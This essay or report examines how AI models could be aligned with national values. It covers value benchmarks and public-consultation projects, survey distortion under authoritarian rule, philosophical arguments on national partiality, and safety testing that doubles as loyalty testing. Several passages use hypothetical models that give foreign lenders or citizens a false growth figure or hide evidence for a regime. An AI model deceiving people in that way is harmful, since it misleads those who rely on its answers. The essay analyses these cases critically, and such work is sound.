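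*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model fits South Korea, using 4,000 questions about social values and 6,000 about common knowledge from the school curriculum. For the values questions, the researchers collected 1,644 keywords from news articles and reports on social conflict. GPT-3.5 used these to draft questions, which people then revised. 6,174 Korean adults rated their agreement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with an average of 219 answers per question.

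The researchers discarded answers from people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, and gave more weight to groups that were underrepresented in the online survey. People aged 60 and over, for example, make up about 20 per cent of the population but only 11 per cent of respondents.

A model's score on each question is the share of Koreans who gave the same answer. If 30 per cent chose "agree" and the model does too, it scores 0.30. A model that always picked the most popular answer would average only 0.450, because Koreans are so divided. Merging "strongly agree" with "agree", and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", raises this maximum to 0.626. Lee and colleagues tried a third method, which treats "neutral" as the right answer whenever neither side has a majority.

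| Model | Five options | Three options | Neutral if no majority | Korean knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.450 | 0.626 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Always "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.388 | Not applicable |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.331 | 0.532 | 0.302 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.260 | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.386 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Naver, a Korean company) | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.414 | 0.707 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

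These models are old, but the results show that a model can know a lot about a country without agreeing with its people. HyperCLOVA X knew the most about Korea of the seven models tested, but it ranked second to last on the first two measures of values. It ranked first on the third because it often avoided taking sides. Researchers can't determine from the survey whether a model built for a country should take the more popular side or stay neutral when people there disagree, so they have to decide that when they choose a scoring method.

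The scores seem to reflect what people want. When Koreans compared answers from PaLM-2 and Llama 2, most of them preferred PaLM-2's on 94 of 100 questions. But a small change in wording can move a score. Asking GPT-3.5 how a Korean would answer raised its three-option score from 0.435 to 0.503, and asking how an American would answer raised it to 0.486.

The South Korean government helped fund the project, and an organisation that reviews data for the government approved the result. But ordinary residents supplied the answers, so a model could score well while disagreeing with the government. Residents had less influence over the questions, which depended on what newspapers had covered that year.

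### National values taken from the news

*Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduces NaVAB, a test that draws the values of China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany from published text. The Chinese sources are the foreign ministry's website, the *People's Daily*, Hong Kong government press releases and Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's study app. The American sources are CNN and the *New York Times*, and the British source is the BBC. A high Chinese score therefore means that a model's answers match the views of the Chinese state, while a high American score means that they match the views of two private news organisations that often criticise their government.

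GPT-4 extracted opinions from the articles, about 52,000 for China and between 3,000 and 5,400 for each of the other countries. The researchers expected a nation's values to be coherent, so they used software to find the dominant position in each country's sources and delete statements that departed too far from it. They repeated this five times. This filtering removes the disagreement that KorNAT measures. GPT-4 then turned each remaining statement into a question with two possible answers, the statement and its opposite.

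Most models did well when they had to choose between an original statement and its opposite. On statements expressing the outlets' own views, GPT-4 chose the original 92 per cent of the time for China and 90.5 per cent for the United States. One model is unlikely to share the values of both the Chinese foreign ministry and CNN so completely. Both might accept many of the statements, or the original may simply sound more natural than its opposite. Some items may not concern national values. One sample question the researchers gave GPT-4 as a guide for writing others is about whether racial discrimination affected Barack Obama during his childhood in Indonesia.

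Scores were much lower when models answered in their own words and GPT judged which statement the answer was closer to. They ranged from 26 to 56 per cent, and guessing would give about 50. Scores this close to chance are weak evidence of a model's values, although Shi and colleagues think the two methods support each other because they give similar results across countries.

Shi and colleagues also found that models agreed about equally with the outlets' own statements and with those of people the outlets quoted. They concluded that individuals largely share the values of official media. But editors choose whom to quote, and the software had already deleted the statements that differed most, so the comparison can't show whether a government's account of national values matches its people's. The researchers acknowledge that media sources may not represent a nation's core values or the range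 of its people's views.

The values attributed to a country can depend on the source used, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a survey asks residents whether a finance ministry should publish a low growth figure even if this alarms foreign lenders, and 55 per cent say yes, 30 per cent say no and 15 per cent are neutral. Suppose also that the ministry opposes publication in its press releases, while an opposition newspaper supports it.

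| Source of the national answer | Score if the model says yes | Score if the model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, scored as in KorNAT | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Ministry press releases, scored as in NaVAB | 0 | 1 |
| Opposition newspaper, scored as in NaVAB | 1 | 0 |

A developer could truthfully advertise any of these as a score for alignment with national values. But a developer that trained its model on the ministry's answers would produce regime-serving alignment, even though the test's label refers only to the nation. Shi and colleagues tried such training on a small Llama model, using their own data, and its agreement with Chinese official statements rose from 52 to 62 per cent.

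### Asking the public how a model should behave

A person's opinion about economic statistics doesn't necessarily show how she wants a chatbot to discuss them, so some projects ask people about the model itself. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes one with 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, including samples that match the British and American populations. They filled in a survey about their backgrounds and the behaviour they wanted from a model, then rated models' answers, often on divisive subjects, without being told what a good answer was. Each rating is linked to an anonymous profile, so a developer can see which groups disagree instead of averaging them together, though the data don't determine which group a model should follow.

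An Anthropic project recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for an AI model (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). *C3AI* (2025) explains that participants contributed guidelines and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them as a constitution, and trained a model to follow it.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model trained on a constitution that the public voted on performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own. The same paper warns that this process is a kind of majority rule. A guideline on a subject that splits the public evenly would be unlikely to win enough votes, although a developer may need the most help with those subjects. A new constitution also doesn't guarantee new behaviour, and *C3AI* notes that earlier work had not tested how closely such models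 follow each principle.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests to which people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec and compared the two rankings.

They agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and especially often on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI points out that the model doing the ranking had already learned from data about human preferences, which may have influenced how it interpreted the rules. The 80 per cent figure therefore measures that model as well as the written specification.

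OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review that also considered safety, practical limits and the danger of mass political manipulation. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, says the update affected the guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

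The survey was also too small to reveal national values. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which left an average of fewer than 40 for each of the other 18 countries. Participants had to read English, which excluded most people in some of those countries. The public could influence the rules, but OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the answers and made the final decision.

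### When an honest answer is risky

These methods rely on people saying what they think. In a country that punishes dissent, someone who gets a call or an online questionnaire about the government can't be sure who will see the answers. In direct surveys in China, about 90 per cent of people usually say they support the Communist Party, but some may be afraid to say otherwise.

A list experiment reduces people's fear of answering a sensitive question honestly by hiding each person's answer. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". People report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.50 and the second averages 2.17, the difference of 0.67 means that about 67 per cent of people agree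 with the sensitive statement.

The method doesn't hide every respondent's view of Xi. Someone who agrees with all four statements reveals that they support him, and someone who agrees with none reveals that they don't. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

In *Support for government in China*, Hickel cites several such experiments, including one by Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), who surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. They asked about the same statements both directly and through lists.

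| Statement | Agreed when asked directly, June 2020 | Estimate from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

Fear also seemed much more common in the list experiment. When asked directly, only 8 per cent of those who would not protest gave fear as the reason. The lists suggested that nearly 40 per cent of all respondents would stay away from a protest because they feared repression.

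Carter, Carter and Schick consider their estimates of support an upper limit, because some people may still have worried about online surveillance. Other experiments listed by Hickel measure slightly different things, such as trust in national leaders, and mostly find levels between 62 and 77 per cent. An earlier experiment, from 2016, found that direct questions overstated trust by only 4 percentage points, but it used face-to-face interviews, in which people may have felt less anonymous.

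A majority still expressed support for the Chinese government in most of the experiments, so these results don't show that most Chinese people secretly oppose it. But a test based on direct questions could badly misrepresent the minority. If 94 per cent of people appear to support Xi, a developer might treat critics as a tiny fringe, when critics and undecided people together could be a third of the population.

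Fear distorts surveys more in some autocracies than in others. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues found a gap of only about 7 points between direct and indirect measures of support for Vladimir Putin. A developer therefore can't correct every survey by subtracting the same amount.

List experiments are also too imprecise for a large test like KorNAT. If researchers split 220 people into two equal groups, and the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about plus or minus 26 percentage points. Cutting it to 5 points would take about 6,000 people for each sensitive question. Many value questions, such as those about family life, may be safe to ask directly, but questions about protest, censorship or national leaders matter most for detecting regime-serving alignment.

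Even a perfectly anonymous survey would still count as satisfied those citizens who have adjusted to what they were allowed to know.

### What a survey can decide

A good survey can show what people say they value, how much they disagree and, if they can answer safely, whether they endorse what their government says on their behalf. Its questions need to be specific. For example, nearly all Russians might endorse historical memory, one of their government's official values, but disagree about whether an AI model should discuss Soviet war crimes.

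A survey can show which answer is most popular, but someone still has to decide whether a model should follow it. Some test developers don't use surveys at all. *VALCON* (2026) derives 158 principles from well-known theories of human values. Under one of them, "National Harmony", a model should help people protect their rights lawfully, and advice on bypassing rules to avoid surveillance counts as a violation. This may be sensible where courts control surveillance, but elsewhere it could stop a model from helping a journalist hide a source from the government. *VALCON* tested its principles in Chinese and English for China, the United States and Portugal, and found that they influenced models' answers in all three. It says that this does not prove the principles are universal or free of cultural bias.

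Suppose an honest survey found that 70 per cent of citizens wanted chatbots to repeat the official growth figure until after an election, even if it was false. A model that repeated a false figure would match the majority's preference, but it would still deceive a voter from the other 30 per cent who asked for the true one. Surveying more people would not show whether the majority had any right to demand that.

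## Whether an AI may favour one nation: the moral arguments

Most people accept that a government may do more for its own citizens than for foreigners, for instance by paying for their schools and hospitals. A government might also want an AI model that favours its citizens. Philosophers disagree about why such favouritism is permissible, and their answers imply different limits on what the model may do.

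### Duties to compatriots

The philosopher David Miller has given the best-known defence of favouring compatriots. He starts with relationships that nearly everyone thinks create special duties, such as friendship, and asks why they do. He argues that the relationship must be valuable in itself, it must not depend on injustice, and the duties must be essential to it. Friendship meets the last condition because someone who never does more for his friends than for strangers does not really have friends. Miller argues that nations can meet these conditions too, because compatriots share an identity and want to govern themselves together.

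According to *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back*, he holds that justice requires equality among compatriots but only that foreigners have enough. He also accepts duties to respect everyone's human rights and to treat other nations fairly. A model that followed his view could help a domestic company win an export order, but not help anyone take water that foreigners need to live.

Friendship may be a poor comparison. *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* discusses the philosopher Nils Holtug's objection that people have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of their compatriots. A defender can answer that strangers may still share institutions, a language and a history. But an appeal to shared history requires that history to be real, and a model that taught citizens an invented national past would create loyalty to a community that never existed.

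### General duties with a local address

Robert Goodin denies that nationality matters in itself. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), he points out that states must treat foreigners better than citizens in some respects. A government may conscript its citizens and tax what they earn abroad, but it may not do either to foreigners living elsewhere. It may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory even if citizens downstream lose water, but it may not dam a river that crosses a border if foreigners downstream would lose water. Citizens have a stronger claim to the state's help, but foreigners often have a stronger claim not to be harmed by it.

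Goodin takes these examples from international law as it stood in the 1980s and treats settled law as a rough guide to settled morality. The law could be wrong, but the pattern still needs explaining. If nationality made every duty stronger, a state would have to be more careful about harming its own citizens than about harming foreigners.

One explanation is that a country resembles a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Goodin rejects this because countries support citizens too severely disabled ever to contribute, which a club would have no reason to do. Countries also often deny full membership to foreign workers who have contributed for years, though a club would have every reason to admit them.

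His own explanation is that everyone has duties to everyone, but people carry them out badly if they all try to help at once. A crowded beach has a lifeguard so that a hundred rescuers don't get in each other's way, and a hospital assigns each patient a particular doctor. Similarly, each state is responsible for one group of people, and its "special" duties to them are general duties assigned to it.

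Goodin's account puts a condition on partiality that Miller's lacks. A lawyer may argue hard for one client because the other side has a lawyer too. Goodin thinks a state may likewise press its citizens' claims only on the presumption that everyone has a competent protector. If two countries are negotiating a debt and both have capable AI models, each model may argue for its own side. If only the lender can afford one, the justification fails, and the lender may have to help the borrower get proper advice. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, putting compatriots first is often wrong.

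A review published by the Carnegie Council describes a related condition set by the political theorist Richard Vernon, that outsiders must be free to set up viable states of their own. The reviewer finds that this condition becomes more demanding as Vernon's argument develops, though at first it seems to require only that others leave outsiders alone, for example by not invading them or dumping nuclear waste on their land. Leaving countries alone is also not enough in the case of AI, because a country with no engineers or chips gains little from a promise that nobody will stop it building a model.

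### Two cosmopolitan arguments

Peter Singer gives nationality much less weight. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care, he argued that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. A man who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if he ruins his clothes. For Singer, a child thousands of miles away has the same claim to the man's help if he can help that child just as effectively.

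*Fellow-Citizens, Foreigners, and Statistical Lives*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, imagines beings who simply care more about people born on Tuesdays. Nationality isn't obviously as irrelevant as day of birth, but the post notes that most fellow citizens don't have the deep personal relations that could justify favouring one's own child. It still advises against trying to become wholly impartial at once because, given human psychology, the attempt might make people care less about everyone. It recommends that people instead extend to foreigners the concern they already feel for compatriots.

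This defence of partiality is weaker for an AI model, because a developer who trains a model to count everyone's interests equally does not have to overcome an attachment to a homeland. But voters and officials would still have ordinary human loyalties, and might refuse to pay for a model that ignored those loyalties.

Thomas Pogge asks for less self-sacrifice. He holds that rich countries already harm the world's poor by imposing unfair rules on trade, loans and property, and that they have a duty to stop. Someone who thinks compatriots come first can accept this, because it is a duty to stop doing harm, not a duty to give charity. But it is hard to decide what counts as harm. For example, a model could, without saying anything false, help a rich country write a trade agreement that ruins a poor country.

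### What a partial model may do

None of these arguments was originally about AI. The table applies them to five things that a state might ask of a model.

| Request | Miller | Goodin | Singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve citizens first when computing power is short | Yes, if foreigners' basic rights are safe | Yes, if foreigners have a service of their own | Only if this does the most good |
| Argue the nation's side in a negotiation | Yes, within fair terms | Yes, if the other side has a capable advocate | Only if this leads to a better result for everyone |
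| Keep the nation's bargaining limit secret | Usually | Usually, on the same condition | Depends on the effects |
| Give a foreign lender a false growth figure | No, it is unfair | No, it harms the lender | Almost never |
| Help divert water that foreigners need to live | No | No | No |

The arguments differ most on whether an AI may help one nation more than others, and much less on whether it may deceive or seriously harm foreigners. Even the philosopher most sympathetic to nations therefore offers little support for a state that wants its model to lie to foreigners.

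A model's silence is harder to judge. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) distinguishes laws that require a model to leave something out from laws that require it to say something false. Europe's "right to be forgotten", for example, can require search services to remove links about a person. Kazeev and Phan think a developer can comply honestly with a law that requires omission by reading it as narrowly as possible and telling users that it affects the answers. If a government demands a false statement, the model can decline to discuss the subject if the law permits silence. Otherwise, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

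Disclosure is essential to this compromise. If the model's answer covered only last year's two good quarters, it would mislead the lender even though it contained nothing false. The lender could protect itself if it knew that the law restricted the model's answers about the economy.

### When a government may speak for its people

Miller's argument concerns what compatriots owe each other. It justifies a government's control over a model only if the government really acts for them.

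Bernard Williams offers a test of a state's legitimacy in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He thought the first political question was how to secure order, safety and the conditions for trust and cooperation. A state that answers it by terrorising people becomes part of the problem it was supposed to solve. A state must therefore offer a justification of its power to each person it claims to rule, and being strong enough to rule them does not count as one. Williams called this requirement the basic legitimation demand.

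Williams did not think every legitimate state in history had to be liberal, since what makes sense to people as a justification changes over time. But he added a condition, very important for AI, that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if they accept it only because the power it justifies made them accept it.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls asks which societies liberal countries should treat as equals. He distinguishes states, which pursue their interests with little restraint except prudence, from peoples, which offer others fair terms and keep to them if the others do. A "decent" people need not be democratic, but it must not be aggressive, its law must secure basic human rights, and its officials must sincerely believe that the law serves a shared idea of justice. It must also consult its social groups, permit dissent and answer it seriously. A society whose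 ruler respects human rights but gives the population no meaningful part in decisions is therefore not decent.

By Rawls's standard, a decent but undemocratic government could have a public AI model explain family duties in the terms of the country's main religion, but could not use it to hide complaints that officials have a duty to answer. Cosmopolitans, including Pogge, object that Rawls gives a say to peoples instead of individuals. Even proper consultation with a community's representatives may do little for a woman they ignore.

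Williams's test is harder for such a government to pass, because the government has to justify itself to her as well, even if her community's leaders approve of it.

### Why serving the regime needs a stronger defence

Goodin's comparison with lawyers shows how nation-serving and regime-serving alignment differ. A model that presses a nation's case abroad is like a lawyer arguing for a client. The lawyer may go too far, but his relationship with the client explains why he takes sides. If the model instead misleads citizens to keep a government in office, it is like a lawyer who deceives his own client to protect his fee. This deception breaches the government's special duties to its citizens, so the government can't cite those duties to defend it.

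The foreign lender also has its own government, its own analysts and perhaps its own model to protect it. The state assigned to protect the citizen is the one deceiving her. Under Goodin's scheme she would then become the responsibility of every other state, but in practice perhaps nobody would help her.

Under Williams's condition on acceptance, citizens' trust also can't justify a government's control of an AI model if the model produced that trust. Suppose the finance ministry puts its model in every school and phone, citizens read in the model's answers that the economy grew by 3 per cent, and 80 per cent of them then say in a survey that they trust the ministry. If their trust came from the model, it can't justify the ministry's control of the model. The more effectively a regime uses aligned AI to win trust, the less that trust can count in favour of the practice.

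A government could answer that its own survival keeps the peace. If the opposition would start a civil war, a model that protects the regime also protects the population, and Williams put order first. This argument could justify some measures in a real emergency. For example, a central bank could reasonably defend staying silent for three days during a bank run if a parliamentary committee knew and the bank promised to publish the details afterwards. But a government that went further would have to explain why silence wasn't enough, who other than itself had judged the danger, and when the emergency would end. A government that only expects to lose an election can't answer these questions well.

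The claim is that the same lie needs more justification when a government tells it to the people it is supposed to represent. Nation-serving alignment needs this extra justification too when hiding the growth figure from a foreign lender means hiding it from the public. Regime-serving alignment can still be the less harmful of the two, since a model that flatters a president is less dangerous than one that helps an army starve a foreign city.

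### The moral case for sovereign AI

Arguments against partiality can overlook that a country without its own model would more likely use a foreign company's model than a neutral one. That company's staff choose the training text, write the rules and decide which answers to reward, and the country's citizens can't vote them out.

Self-determination gives the country a reason to object. If a foreign company's model helps to teach children, advise patients and draft judgments, its defaults settle questions that the country's own politics should settle. Examples are how much doctors should tell a dying patient's family, and whether a teacher should present a disputed colonial war as a crime or a rebellion. A people that Rawls would call free and independent has a claim to discuss these matters itself, even if the company would have chosen well.

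Language gives a more practical reason to adapt an AI to a country. Kazeev and Phan oppose aligning AI with locally popular values, but they accept that a competent model must adapt to local circumstances. Whether a contract is enforceable, for example, depends on the country. They note that tests of models' legal ability focus on English and often assume American law. A shopkeeper in Peru could therefore get a fluent answer about the wrong legal system. Advice to look after oneself first may also be poor where grandparents, parents and children depend on one another.

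Will Kymlicka's defence of national cultures connects language with freedom. In a Practical Ethics commenter's summary, people need a culture to give them meaningful choices and something like a nation-state to sustain that culture. When a language disappears from schools, offices and now chatbots, its speakers have fewer choices about how to live using it.

A few companies' values can also be mistaken for global ones. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles. Companies had written the largest share, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. He warns that building one moral doctrine into powerful technology could lead to domination, even if the doctrine's proponents are convinced it is true.

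These arguments justify public money for training text in small languages, local control over what a school model teaches, and the right to inspect and change a system that a country depends on. They don't establish that the government alone should choose the answers. The objection that citizens never authorised a foreign company to do so also applies to a ministry that nobody can remove.

### People who do not share the nation's values

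The case for self-determination also applies to groups within a country. If Koreans may object to a model that represents them in American terms, then a Kurdish speaker in Turkey may object to one that represents her in Turkish terms. A state that raises the first objection against Silicon Valley but rejects the second from its own minorities needs a reason other than self-determination. According to the same Practical Ethics comment, Kymlicka also defends minority cultures, and big tensions remain between this and his support for nation-states.

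Dissenters pose a different problem, because they may belong to the majority culture but reject what officials say about it. *Duties to nations* raises the objection to Miller that if special duties come from attachment, people who don't identify with any national group seem to have none. Yet the state expects the same duties from them as from everyone else. A model that assumed every user felt attached to the nation would misrepresent these people.

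Goodin's account handles this better, because a state is responsible for all its citizens whether or not they feel any loyalty. His objection to the treatment of foreign workers also applies to AI, since a public model that helped only citizens would neglect a foreign worker who had paid taxes in the country for 20 years.

The surveys described earlier found more disagreement within countries than between them, so a government could sincerely describe "our values" and still leave out millions of people. In response, a model could describe the disagreement when users ask about a contested subject, and follow a single national answer only where people need a common rule, such as which side of the road to drive on.

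### Whether relativism gives the state authority

Some defenders of national alignment make a deeper claim. They hold that moral truth is relative to cultures, so that nothing is simply right or wrong and each society has its own standard. They then conclude that each state may define good conduct for the AI used on its territory. The argument has these steps:

1. What is right depends on the standards of a culture.
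2. This country has its own culture.
3. So what is right here depends on that culture's standards.
4. The state determines what those standards are.
5. So the state may define good conduct for AI here.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three. Even if a culture's standards determine what is right, a government can be mistaken about those standards, just as it can be mistaken about the grammar of the national language. The standards may even condemn the government, since many traditions teach that rulers must hear complaints and tell the truth. A dissident who cites those teachings may understand the culture better than the government does.

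Relativism doesn't protect a country from foreign values either. In *Morality* (1972), Williams criticised people who infer that, because "right" means "right for a given society", it is wrong for other societies to interfere. The conclusion relies on a rule against interference that is supposed to bind everyone, and relativists deny that such rules exist. If an American company's culture approves of spreading its values abroad, a consistent relativist can say only that this is wrong by some other society's standards.

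Disagreement between cultures doesn't prove relativism, since some cultures could be mistaken. But even if relativism is true, it gives a government no authority. Gabriel adds that metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, matters less here than it seems to, because developers can align AI only with somebody's *beliefs* about value. They would have to decide whose beliefs to use whether or not relativism is true.

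### The difficulty for universal standards

Similarly, if some moral truths are universal, being right about one does not give someone the authority to decide the question for others. Suppose parents everywhere should not hit their children. It doesn't follow that a company which believes this may build it into every family's chatbot. Rawls also observed that reasonable people continue to disagree about how to live even after considering the evidence, so the company may have no way to show them that it is right.

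The disagreements are large. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF's 2014 estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide suffer violent discipline in a given month, and a 2023 report that 67 countries still criminalised same-sex relations. A developer must either let its model follow local opinion everywhere, and so endorse things the developer publicly condemns, or have it overrule hundreds of millions of people.

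Their solution is a universal minimum for AI: competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They acknowledge that critics may call this list Western, but reply that each item can be measured against something other than opinion. A statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the model's own estimate of what is true, regardless of how many people approve of it.

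This reply works well for the growth figure, because a false 3 per cent is false in every culture. It works less well for the examples that Kazeev and Phan find most troubling. By their count, corporal punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a standard of lawfulness doesn't rule it out. An accurate description of the harm to children could still leave open what parents may do. Judging that hitting children is wrong requires a further moral principle, which brings back the question of who chooses it for the model.

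Lawfulness is also a weak protection against the state. By lawfulness, Kazeev and Phan mean predictable rules that bind officials as well as citizens, but an oppressive law can be predictable too. Universal standards are therefore easiest to justify where facts settle the matter, or where nearly every tradition can find its own reasons to agree. On other questions, people need a fair way to decide.

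### Three procedures and one river

Gabriel describes three procedures for choosing principles under disagreement. An invented case shows how each would guide a model that advises two countries during a drought. A river flows through Upland, which has 2 million people, and then through Lowland, which has 6 million. In a normal year it supplies 100 units of water, enough for everyone. This year it supplies 60.

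| | Basic household needs | Farms | Total in a normal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upland | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Lowland | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Upland could take its usual 40 units and leave 20, which is 10 fewer than Lowland's households need. A model that served only Upland might recommend this.

The first procedure is to look for an **overlapping consensus**, principles that people with different beliefs can all accept for their own reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best candidate, since their defenders have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. If both countries accept a right to water for basic needs, the model must reserve 10 units for Upland's households and 30 for Lowland's. Upland can then take at most 30 units.

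Gabriel notes that rights *to* goods have less support than rights against harm. This gap is smaller in the river example, because Lowland is asking its neighbour not to divert water that already reaches it, rather than asking for a gift. Goodin uses the same case of diverted water.

There is no consensus on how to divide the remaining twenty units, which are for farms. Both countries may sign a declaration in favour of "fairness" and mean different things by it. Equal percentage cuts would give Upland 24 units and Lowland 36, while equal shares per person would give them 15 and 45. Gabriel worries that the shared words in AI ethics codes can hide real disagreement in the same way.

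The second procedure is Rawls's **veil of ignorance**. People choose rules without knowing who they will be, so nobody can favour himself. Suppose each country has a million farmers, who are the poorest people in both. Without river water, an Upland farmer earns $3,000 this year and a Lowland farmer earns $1,400. Each unit of water for a country's farms raises the income of each of its farmers by $100. Someone who might be any of these people and wanted to protect the worst off would give 2 units to Upland's farms and 18 to Lowland's, so that every farmer earned $3,200. With household water included, Upland gets 12 units and Lowland 48.

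The answer depends on what the choosers care about. If each unit raised incomes in Upland by $200 instead, people who wanted the highest average income would send all 20 units there. It also depends on who is behind the veil. Gabriel suggests that individuals might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst off. But when Rawls wrote about international affairs, he put representatives of *peoples* behind the veil, and he rejected a worldwide rule of that kind. Representatives who didn't know which country was theirs might split the farm water equally, giving Upland 20 units and Lowland 40.

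The third procedure, **social choice**, combines people's actual views, for instance by voting. If all 8 million people vote and each wants as much water as possible for his own country, Lowland's majority takes all 60 units, which is its normal supply, and Upland's households get nothing. If each country has one vote, the result is a tie, and while the two argue, Upland can keep taking 40 because it is upstream. Gabriel asks whether such votes should represent individuals or states, and in this example the answer determines which country runs short of water.

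| Procedure | Upland | Lowland |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus on basic needs | 10 to 30 | 30 to 50 |
| Veil of ignorance, individuals protecting the worst off | 12 | 48 |
| Veil of ignorance, representatives of peoples | 20 | 40 |
| One vote per person | 0 | 60 |
| One vote per country | No decision | No decision |

Social choice theory also has a deeper problem. Gabriel cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Discussion can still help when counting votes doesn't, since Lowland's voters might give up some water once they learned that Upland's households would have none.

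Gabriel suggests combining the procedures, and in the river case there is a sensible order for doing so. First, rights protect the 40 units for households. The veil of ignorance then rules out arguments that people would make only if they knew which side they were on, and finally negotiators who answer to both populations settle what is left. The model can calculate the results of each proposal, but it has no authority to choose among them.

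All of this assumes that the countries share honest figures. Suppose they agree to split the farm water equally, but Upland's model gives Lowland a falsely low figure of 50 units for the river's supply. Lowland then expects 35 units and Upland quietly keeps 25, which is 5 more than its share. A fair procedure can't correct a lie about the amount of water, so the two countries need to be honest with each other before they agree on how to divide it.

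### When values become hard to revise

Some choices about AI may be much harder to reverse than a bad division of water, which can be corrected the next year. Lock-in happens when a society's values become so entrenched that people can no longer easily revise them. This risk is a reason for caution even for someone who thinks present national values are good.

Gabriel argues against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices without recognising them. National values can also change quickly. In 1959, about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum opposed letting women vote in national elections, but in 1971 about two thirds supported it. A model aligned with the 1959 result would either have been out of date within 12 years or have helped to prevent the change.

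Laws and constitutions can also entrench values, but people outside the government still teach, publish and argue against those values. If most people learn about public life from one model, their opinions may grow closer to its answers. Surveys would then seem to confirm that the model reflects national values, and later models would learn from what these people wrote. Gabriel wants principles that people still endorse after seeing them in practice. By Williams's standard, that endorsement would be worth little if the model had produced it.

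Like a government, a company whose model dominates the world could entrench its own outlook, and so could well-meaning people who wrote a universal code. Kazeev and Phan call their minimum standard non-negotiable, but they also want developers to publish each version with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. They need to allow such challenges in case part of the standard turns out to be wrong.

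Some entrenchment is still desirable. Few people would want the ban on slavery to depend on the latest survey, and a right to basic water is useful only if it still applies after a bad harvest. The rules that most deserve entrenchment are those that help people discover mistakes, such as rules protecting access to accurate figures and freedom to criticise the government. Aligning AI with a regime's interests weakens these rules first. A nation that has chosen the wrong values can still correct them if its citizens can find out what is happening and say so, but if a model hides the evidence, they may not realise that anything needs correcting.

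## Governance problems and proposed safeguards

Most proposals for making AI safer give governments more power over models, since governments have the laws, inspectors and budgets to make companies comply. Anyone judging such a proposal therefore has to ask whether it would still protect people if the government were the threat.

### When the safety tester also tests for loyalty

Governments have good reasons to test powerful models, since few people would want a company to decide alone whether its own model can help someone make a biological weapon. But an agency that can block a model for being dangerous can also block one because it doesn't serve the government's interests, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason applied.

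Suppose a national safety institute asks every model 100 questions about weapons and 100 about "public stability", and requires at least 90 acceptable answers in each set. Model A scores 98 on weapons but only 70 on stability, because its answers repeatedly dispute the official growth figure. Model B scores 91 on weapons and 96 on stability. The institute approves B, bans A and announces only that A "failed its safety test". The public loses the model that was better at refusing to help with weapons, and isn't told that A was banned for its answers about the growth figure.

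China already combines the two kinds of test. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the Chinese cyberspace regulator makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, at least ten times the number in the published standard. About half concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. In Russia, the FSB will help write the criteria for the planned test of values.

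Publishing separate scores would have exposed the institute in the example. Publishing the questions is harder, because questions about weapons may give attackers ideas and developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. Political questions carry only the risk that developers will train to the test, so an institute could release them after each round and write new ones for the next. A government that wanted a loyalty test would be unlikely to release its questions voluntarily, so the legislature would have to require it.

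Some well-meant proposals could make the problem worse. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model for high-risk uses might need a certificate of legal compliance from the government or a body it approves. Where the law forbids criticism of the president, a model would have to avoid such criticism to be certified.

### The censor's toolkit

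Ball and Hackemann warn that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". They think that every improvement in the safeguards also improves the censorship, which is a stronger claim than that one method can serve two purposes.

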